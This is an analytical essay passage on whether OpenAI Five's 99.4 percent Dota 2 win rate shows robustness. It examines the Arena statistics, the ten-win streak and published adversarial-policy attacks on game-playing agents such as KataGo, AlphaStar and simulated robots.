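However, the Google AI researcher Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that OpenAI Five "has proven very brittle", because players who were not champions needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

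This remark is part of a wider argument about skill and data, in which Chollet compares the neural networks of the time to a lookup table that stores a response for every situation it has met. In a new situation, the table returns the response for the most similar one stored. With enough examples it can play any video game well, and more examples will improve its play, but it never gets better at handling situations unlike all its examples. On this view, OpenAI Five's victories over professionals reflect the amount of data it had, and its defeats by unfamiliar play are to be expected.

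Chollet has the main facts right, but "reliably" and the plural "strategies" go further than the published results, which contain one streak of ten wins and, by WIN.gg's count, a streak of at least three by a second team. The defeats also don't show that OpenAI Five worked like a lookup table, since human teams also lose to plans they haven't seen before. A human team would probably have changed something well before its tenth defeat in a row, but OpenAI had frozen OpenAI Five's policy, and no frozen system can learn between games, however well it generalizes.

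Brockman had already answered a similar criticism in a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced. He wrote that after the 2018 defeats, people said OpenAI Five couldn't do strategy, so OpenAI trained it for longer. Now that it was losing 0.7 percent of its games against "the entire Internet", they said it couldn't adapt. He was right that more training had resolved much of the first criticism. But a low loss rate doesn't show that the system could adapt, because a completely rigid system would also rarely lose if few of its opponents knew how to beat it.

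Chollet and Brockman also use "robust" differently. Chollet uses it for handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when a program recognizes cats in photographs it was not trained on. He uses "flexibility" for coping with situations that a system's makers could not have foreseen. Winning 99.4 percent of games against the public is fairly good evidence of robustness in Chollet's sense. Brockman's "hard to subvert" requires more, because it involves opponents who are trying to make the system fail. Split-pushing does not fit neatly into either of Chollet's categories. OpenAI could have foreseen it, since Dota players had known about it for years, but it was probably rare in OpenAI Five's training.

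### How a high average can include a terrible matchup

A win rate is an average over everything that opponents try. If s stands for a strategy, the win rate W is:

W = Σ p(s) × w(s)

p(s) is the share of games in which opponents use strategy s, w(s) is the share of those games that OpenAI Five wins, and Σ sums over all strategies. A strategy here includes how well a team carries it out, so expert and clumsy split-pushing count separately.

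Exploitability depends on the smallest w(s), even if opponents rarely use the strategy s that produces it. An opponent who knows this strategy can choose it every time and will win 1 − w(s) of the games. The average win rate also depends on p(s), which can change suddenly, as it did when the rock player's opponents all switched to paper.

Suppose that opponents used some strategy in 0.3 percent of the Arena's games and beat the bots with it 80 percent of the time. That would be about 22 games, of which humans would win 17 or 18. The other 24 or 25 human wins would be spread over more than 7,200 games, so OpenAI Five would win 99.66 percent of those. Its overall win rate would be:

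W = 0.997 × 0.9966 + 0.003 × 0.20 = 0.994

OpenAI reported the 99.4 percent win rate. The next table shows how OpenAI Five would fare if the strategy became more popular.

| Share of games in which opponents use the strategy | OpenAI Five's win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 59.8% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

The 80 percent is invented. Nobody has published how often teams in the Arena tried each strategy, so the real values of p(s) and w(s) are unknown.

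The average does put a limit on how badly OpenAI Five can have done against common strategies. It lost 0.58 percent of its games in total, and no single strategy can account for more losses than that. It follows that:

w(s) ≥ 1 − 0.0058 / p(s)

If opponents used a strategy in a tenth of all games, OpenAI Five must have won at least 94 percent of those games. For a strategy used in 1 percent of games, the minimum drops to 42 percent. If a strategy was used in 42 games or fewer, OpenAI Five could have lost every one of them and still won 99.4 percent overall.

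The win rate is therefore strong evidence of how well OpenAI Five did against common ways of playing, but almost no evidence of how well it did against rare ones. The ten straight wins against OpenAI Five made up only 0.14 percent of the games, and without them its win rate would have been 99.6 percent instead of 99.4.

### The margin of error on 42 losses

A margin of error, like the one that comes with an opinion poll, is the usual way to express doubt about a percentage. For a rare event such as a human win, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

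(r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is 7,257 games, r is the observed loss rate of 42/7,257, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. This gives a loss rate between 0.43 and 0.78 percent.

This calculation treats the games as 7,257 independent trials, which they were not. One team supplied ten of the 42 human wins, and ten wins by one team are much weaker evidence about the public as a whole than one win each by ten teams. A rough correction treats each team as a single unit, so that the uncertainty depends on the sum of the squares of the teams' wins. That sum would be 42 if 42 teams had won once each, but one team won ten times and 28 teams shared the other 32 wins, so it is between 140 and 152. The margin of error grows with the square root of this sum, so it almost doubles, and the interval becomes roughly 0.25 to 0.9 percent. The true uncertainty is probably larger,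 because some players won with more than one team and teams copied one another.

Even a perfect interval would estimate only how often OpenAI Five loses to the same kind of volunteers playing the same mix of strategies. A million more games with that mix would have measured the average very precisely, but they would not have shown how OpenAI Five does against a strategy that nobody tried.

### What ten wins in a row imply

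The ten-win streak is more direct evidence of whether OpenAI Five could be exploited. A team that plays ten games and wins them all probably has a better than 74 percent chance of winning each game. With a lower chance, it would win all ten less than one time in twenty, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05.

That figure would be fair only if someone had picked the team before the Arena opened. The team became known because it won ten in a row, and the luckiest of 3,193 teams will look better than it is. To correct for this, suppose that all 3,193 teams played ten games and had the same chance of winning each one. If that chance were 33 percent, the probability that at least one team won all ten would be one in twenty. This overcorrects for luck, because most teams played only two or three games. At most 725 teams can have played ten, and with 725 teams the chance of winning each game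 would have to be 38 percent to give the same probability.

The team may also have lost many games that the reports leave out. Forty games of 45 minutes take 30 hours, which is about as long as anyone spent in the Arena. A team with a 57 percent chance of winning each game has about a one in twenty chance of winning ten in a row at some point in forty games. So the missing losses alone could lower the estimate from 74 to 57 percent. Allowing for both problems, as far as the total of 7,257 games permits, lowers it to about 32 percent.

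This team's real chance of winning could be anywhere from about a third to nearly certain. Even a third is more than fifty times the 0.58 percent of games that humans won overall. Luck cannot explain that gap, so the public's average does not show how OpenAI Five did against this team.

These estimates assume that the team's chances stayed the same all weekend. More likely, the team lost at first, worked out its method and then won. In that case the early losses matter little, because exploitability measures how well an opponent does once it knows what to do. But the estimate can't simply start from the first game of the streak, because the wins would then determine which games count.

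OpenAI could have avoided this problem by inviting the team to play ten more games against the same frozen policy and counting every result. If the team had won at least eight, its chance of winning each game would probably have been about even or better. The games would have taken one working day, but no source reports such a series.

### Whether the public improved

By WIN.gg's count, humans won three of the first 1,000 games. Their win rate then roughly doubled, apparently because the community was learning how to win.

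The numbers are only weak evidence of this. If the 42 wins had been scattered at random through the weekend, three or fewer would have fallen in the first 1,000 games about 15 percent of the time. The ten-win streak also came from one team's discovery, and counting it as a single win raises the probability to nearly a third.

But teams could have learned to beat OpenAI Five even if the overall win rate stayed flat. If one team goes from losing every game to winning ten in a row, the overall rate moves by less than a seventh of a percentage point. Tracking individual teams would reveal more, for example by comparing each team's first game with its fifth and checking whether teams that had read the shared advice improved faster. The first comparison should have been possible at the time, since the public leaderboard listed every result.

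### How thorough the search was

Brockman's argument depends on how likely the players were to find an exploit if there was one. Suppose that one team in a thousand would discover a particular trick while playing. With 3,193 teams, the probability that at least one discovers it is:

1 − 0.999^3193 ≈ 0.96

An easy trick for beating OpenAI Five would have spread, as tricks against the one-against-one bot did in 2017. None spread in 2019, so Brockman was probably right that OpenAI Five had no weakness that ordinary players could stumble upon and use.

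The same calculation is much less reassuring about exploits that are harder to find. If only one team in 30,000 would discover a trick, it had about a 10 percent chance of turning up in the Arena. The ten-win method seems to have been hard to find, since only one or two teams are known to have mastered a winning strategy. A trick that one team in 3,193 would find has a 37 percent chance of going unnoticed in a test of this size. Other methods about as good may well have gone undiscovered.

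"The entire Internet" is also an exaggeration, since about 15,000 people played in the Arena's competitive mode. Berner and colleagues write that Dota 2 averaged between 500,000 and a million players online at any moment in those years, so 15,000 is at most 3 percent of that number.

Most teams did not try for long, and the average team played 2.3 competitive games. Clayton, in *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*, reported that players were unable to win, but "didn't" would be more accurate than "couldn't" for people who tried twice. At 45 minutes each, all 7,257 games would add up to less than eight months of continuous play, compared with the 45,000 years that OpenAI Five had practised.

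The Arena therefore did little to test N0tail's prediction that OG would win reliably if it could play OpenAI Five fifty times. Few teams in the Arena were as good as OG, and no report mentions any team playing fifty games. Fifty 45-minute games would take more than 37 hours, and the most persistent person in the Arena spent nearly 30 hours there. A team that lost quickly could have fitted in more games.

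The players also had to search for weaknesses by hand. They could play OpenAI Five only on OpenAI's servers, and only until Sunday night. With a private copy, they could have practised one critical moment hundreds of times, such as the minute when the bots decide whether to defend their base, or trained a program to look for weaknesses. But the bots did not change during the event, players shared notes, and developers answered questions, which is more help than many attackers get.

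Thousands of teams played a couple of games each, so they were likely to find easy exploits but not difficult ones. A more thorough test would have been to give ten strong teams their own copies of OpenAI Five for a month and pay them for every reliable way to win that they found. If all ten had failed, Brockman would have had a much better case for calling the system hard to subvert.

### Why beating the champions does not settle the question

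OpenAI Five beat OG, and OG would presumably have beaten almost any team in the Arena. If a single number could describe how good each team is, a team weaker than OG could have beaten OpenAI Five only by luck.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive when it works this way. Each player v has a rating f(v), and only the difference between two ratings matters. The Elo system used in chess is closely related. It gives the probability that player v beats player w as:

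P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

The constant α sets the scale of the ratings. Under this formula, odds multiply. Suppose OpenAI Five beats OG four times out of five, or odds of 4 to 1, and OG beats the ten-win team just as often. OpenAI Five should then beat the ten-win team at odds of 16 to 1. That team would win one game in 17, and would win ten in a row about once in two trillion attempts.

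These odds are made up, and there is no record of OG playing the ten-win team. But under the Elo model, a team that usually beats OpenAI Five must be rated higher than OpenAI Five, and therefore higher than any team OpenAI Five usually beats. Either the ten-win team was better at Dota than the world champions, at least in this 17-hero version, or one rating per team is not enough to predict who wins. The second explanation is much more likely.

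Balduzzi and colleagues contrast transitive games with cyclic ones, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which every player's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. Few games are purely one or the other, and the researchers prove that any game of the kind they study can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Their experiments used versions of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two sides divide their armies among several battlefields and the side with more troops on a battlefield takes it. There is a cycle even in a small version where each team divides five heroes among three lanes and wins by taking more lanes than its opponent.

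| Plan | Top lane | Middle lane | Bottom lane | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hero | 2 heroes | 2 heroes | Plan C |
| B | 2 heroes | 3 heroes | 0 heroes | Plan A |
| C | 3 heroes | 1 hero | 1 hero | Plan B |

Plan A beats Plan C by giving up the top lane and taking the other two. In the same way, Plan B beats Plan A by giving up the bottom lane, and Plan C beats Plan B by giving up the middle, so none of the three is best.

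Real Dota is far more complicated, because heroes move between lanes during the game and a skilled team can win with a poor plan. But teams still have to decide how to divide five heroes across a map, and the ten-win team won by dividing them differently from its opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues, who did not study Dota, note that cycles often arise in games where players move at the same time or cannot see everything, and both are true of Dota.

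An observer who has seen only some of the possible opponents can easily miss a cycle. Someone who has watched rock play paper, but has never seen scissors, will conclude that paper is the better choice. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in any finite group of players, one that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Before the Arena, split-pushing could have looked like an outdated strategy that posed no threat to OpenAI Five.

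Most of the Arena's results still look like those of a transitive game, in which the stronger side nearly always wins. So the cyclic part of the game hardly affected the average, though it mattered a great deal to the few teams that knew how to use it.

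## Evidence from other game-playing systems

No one appears to have trained a program specifically to beat OpenAI Five. Researchers have searched much harder for weaknesses in other game-playing systems, and their results give some idea of what a longer search might have found in Dota 2.

### A larger public test in a similar game

The closest parallel is Tencent's agent for Honor of Kings, a five-a-side mobile game with lanes, towers and waves of soldiers much like Dota 2's. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye et al., 2020) describes how the agent was trained by self-play to handle 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17. Human opponents could buy any item, whereas OpenAI had removed several from its version of Dota 2.

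Professional teams played the agent every week from February to April 2020. Tencent encouraged them to pick their best heroes and try different strategies. The agent won 40 of the 42 matches. Ye and colleagues do not break the results down by team, so the results don't show whether any team got better at playing against the agent.

In the first five days of May, Tencent opened the agent to players at about the game's highest rank. They could play repeatedly, and winners received a title and in-game rewards. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7 percent. Its loss rate was about four times OpenAI Five's, but the comparison means little because the games were different and Tencent's entrants were a more select group.

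The test had 88 times as many games as the Arena, so its average is very precise. Ye and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.04 percentage points. But they don't report whether any team won repeatedly. A hundred teams could each have won fifty in a row and still accounted for only a third of the humans' 14,767 wins, or no team may have won more than a few times. The much smaller Arena is more informative about exploitability because reporters recorded how often individual teams won.

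The games also differ in ways that matter for split-pushing. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes Honor of Kings as simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map and typically shorter matches. On a smaller map, defenders can probably get back to their base sooner. Tencent's agent sometimes attacked towers without soldiers beside it. If it did this in training too, it had practice against an unusual attack on buildings, and OpenAI Five may have lacked that practice.

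### Attackers trained to beat one opponent

A more direct way to look for a weakness is to freeze a system's policy and train a second program only to beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against simulated robots in one-on-one physical games. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The robots' networks were frozen, and the attackers could play against them without limit but had no access to the networks' internals.

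In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time, and an attacker playing as the blocker won 86 percent. The attacker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78 percent of games, but beat the attacker in 99 percent. The attacker had been winning because the sight of its body disrupted the runner's movements.

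Odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games. The runner could cope with strange opponents in general and still lose to one that had learned which strange behaviour to use. The Arena's players no doubt tried many odd things that failed, but this result suggests that those failures are weak evidence that OpenAI Five could handle a well-chosen odd strategy.

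The attack worked better against some victims than others. In a sumo game, where a wrestler that falls over loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, the attacker won 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had much less success against four-legged robots.

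They then trained the runner against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. But a new attacker, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

These failures resemble OpenAI Five's trouble with Fissure more than its trouble with split-pushing, because a healthy human runner would step around the attacker, whereas good human teams do sometimes lose to split-pushing. The robots were also not known to be better than people at anything, so their weaknesses could have reflected limited skill.

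### A Go attack that people could learn

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained attacker that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Limited skill cannot explain these losses, because KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and far better than any human.

The attacker began with a random network, which would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it won more than half of its games, and later raised the threshold to three quarters. The attacker could also run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's next move, but it could not read the network's parameters.

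The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. They blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker the same way, over about a million games. The second attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

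KataGo normally searches possible continuations before each move. With 4,096 steps of search per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the attacker. With ten million steps, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Without search, it lost all 1,000 games. OpenAI Five also chose its actions directly from its network, so KataGo without search is the closer comparison in this respect, although that version was only about as strong as a weak professional.

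The attacker was bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So a novice could beat the attacker, which could beat KataGo, which could beat any professional. This is a clear example of the cycles that Balduzzi and colleagues describe.

People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the attacker's games:

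1. Build a small group of stones and let the program surround it.
2. Surround the program's stones in turn.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He won again after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous handicap. He also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, because he understood the general idea behind the attack. The attacker itself won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero, since it had been trained into a way of playing that worked on KataGo in particular.

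KataGo's history is relevant to Brockman's argument that somebody would probably have found an easy exploit in OpenAI Five if there had been one. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Most of those people were trying to improve their Go, not to break KataGo, so the Arena was a more deliberate search for exploits. But the Arena was also far shorter, and its players had no program trained to beat OpenAI Five that they could learn from.

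KataGo's developers later added positions from the attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but the researchers trained the attacker further, and it then won 47 percent of games against the new version.

In *Approximate exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2020) trained attackers against copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Their Go attacker won 90 percent of its games when AlphaZero played without search, according to Wang and colleagues. But their chess attacker could beat only an early version of AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues suspected that it could not find a first win to learn from. If so, later versions may still have had a weakness that was hard to find.

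### Training against dedicated exploiters

DeepMind built a search for weaknesses into the training of AlphaStar, its system for the one-against-one strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a "league" with three kinds of player. Main agents are meant to become good at the whole game. Main exploiters train to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. An exploiter only has to find a strategy that works, even if it isn't a good all-round player. A frozen copy of it then joins the league for the main agents to practise against.

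The main agents played half of their training games against past players in the league, choosing the hardest ones most often. The probability of facing player B was:

P(B) = (1 − x(B))^p / Σ (1 − x(C))^p

Here x(B) is the agent's win rate against B, the sum runs over all available players C, and p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, an opponent the agent beats 20 percent of the time gets 64 times the weight of one it beats 90 percent of the time. Vinyals and colleagues wanted this weighting because an agent that practises equally against everyone can ignore a strong but rare counter-strategy and still have a high average win rate. OpenAI Five's training also favoured difficult opponents, but they were all earlier versions of itself.

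DeepMind ran smaller experiments, on one map and with one pairing of StarCraft's three races, to see which parts of the training mattered. This table compares ways of choosing opponents when training includes no exploiters.

| Opponents in training | Rating against test agents | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
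| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced almost as high a rating as the best mixture, but at least one past version could typically beat the self-play agent more often than not. The agent had therefore forgotten how to handle something it once could, and its rating barely reflected this. DeepMind did not test OpenAI Five's mix of 80 percent current self and 20 percent past versions, which lies between the first and last rows.

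Adding main exploiters to the best mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also measured exploitability by having whole leagues compete, each using its best combination of players. The score rose from 6 percent without exploiters to 35 percent with main exploiters and 62 percent with both kinds. This is good evidence that exploiters made the league as a whole harder to exploit. It is weaker evidence about any single agent, because a frozen agent can't switch between players as a league can.

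In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents, which were all-round players, could be ranked fairly well by strength, but the more specialized exploiters disrupted that ranking. An event with mostly all-round opponents, like the Arena weekend, would therefore reveal few cycles even if many were possible.

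AlphaStar's public test cannot show whether training against exploiters would have protected it from a team like the one that won ten games. Its final version won 61 of 90 games on the official StarCraft server and rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. DeepMind used anonymous accounts, partly so that opponents would not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues state that the test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play.

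### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use trained attackers more routinely, though mostly in smaller games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, and instead calculates exploitability exactly. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, notes that exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as games grow. For larger games, researchers have to rely on a trained attacker, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability. *VGC-Bench* (2025) does this for competitive Pokémon.

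The results mostly agree with the Go experiment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that attackers in the fighting game Street Fighter beat agents trained with one common method in 96 percent of games from the left side of the screen and 91 percent from the right. Training in a league helped, but none of the existing methods reliably produced agents that were hard to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that two card-game agents of nearly equal strength were 28 percentage points apart against a trained attacker. That gap comes from one attack per agent, so some of it may be luck.

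*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which also studies a card game, gives a reason to be cautious about Rerun's 98 percent win rate against OpenAI Five. The kind of agent that did best against four outside opponents, including two language models, finished near the bottom of a playoff among the trained agents. Success against systems trained in a similar way can therefore be a poor predictor of success against outside opponents.

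Some results are more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) measured how much attackers could win from an agent in a small three-player version of Liar's Poker. Attackers gained about 1.0 units a round against an early version but only 0.25 against later ones, so more self-play made the agent harder to exploit in this game. A self-play agent for the strategy game Generals.io stayed at the top of the public one-against-one rankings for two months, according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That is far longer than the Arena's 78 hours, though a ranking is still an average over opponents.

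None of these studies measures exploitability in a game between teams. The Generals.io researchers left team play for future work, and a "team" in *VGC-Bench* is one player's set of Pokémon. The ten-win streak from 2019 is still among the most useful evidence for a five-a-side game like Dota 2.

### How far the results carry over to Dota 2

The searches differed enormously in how much play and access they allowed.

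| System | Who looked for a weakness | Access | Amount of play | Best reported result against the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 3,193 human teams | Public servers for 78 hours | 7,257 games | Ten wins in a row |
| Honor of Kings agent | Top-ranked players | Public test for five days | 642,047 games | No individual records |
| Simulated runner | Trained attacker | Unlimited play | 20 million time steps | 86% of games |
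| KataGo | Trained attacker | Unlimited play and use of its network | About 1 million games | 97.3% of games |
| KataGo bot on a public server | One expert with a known method | Public server | 15 games | 14 wins |

No human team could have played as much as KataGo's attacker did, but OpenAI could have trained an attacker. A million Dota games of 45 minutes each would take about 86 years, and in June 2018 OpenAI Five was playing 180 years' worth a day. Even 3 percent of OpenAI Five's total training, the upper limit for the robot attackers, would have taken only about a week at that pace. OpenAI also had earlier versions of OpenAI Five that could have served as easy opponents for the attacker to start on. The attacker might still have found nothing, since Dota is much more complicated than Go, and the chess attack failed even though chess is simpler than Dota.

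KataGo lost at Go, a game with no hidden information. Dota's fog of war gives attackers more ways to mislead a system, but it also hides the system's heroes from them, and a split-pusher who guesses wrong about where the bots are will probably die. It is unclear which effect is larger.

A weakness in a Dota AI is harder for people to exploit because five players have to coordinate. Pelrine played alone and could stop to think before each move, which a Dota team can't do. An AI trained to attack the system might control all five heroes perfectly and win in a way that no human team could reproduce.

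The published attacks may also make these systems look more vulnerable than they are, because researchers are more likely to write up an attack that works. The failed attacks in chess and sumo show that attacks don't always work, even against systems trained mainly by self-play.

KataGo is still a relevant example of a system with a very high win rate and a reliable way to lose. It would have beaten practically every human who played it normally, but one line of play beat it almost every time. This doesn't prove that OpenAI Five had a weakness that anyone could use. Even in Go, the person who tested the method was an expert. To show that people could use KataGo's weakness, the researchers had someone learn the method and then play a counted series of games with it. Nobody has reported doing the same with the ten-win team's method.
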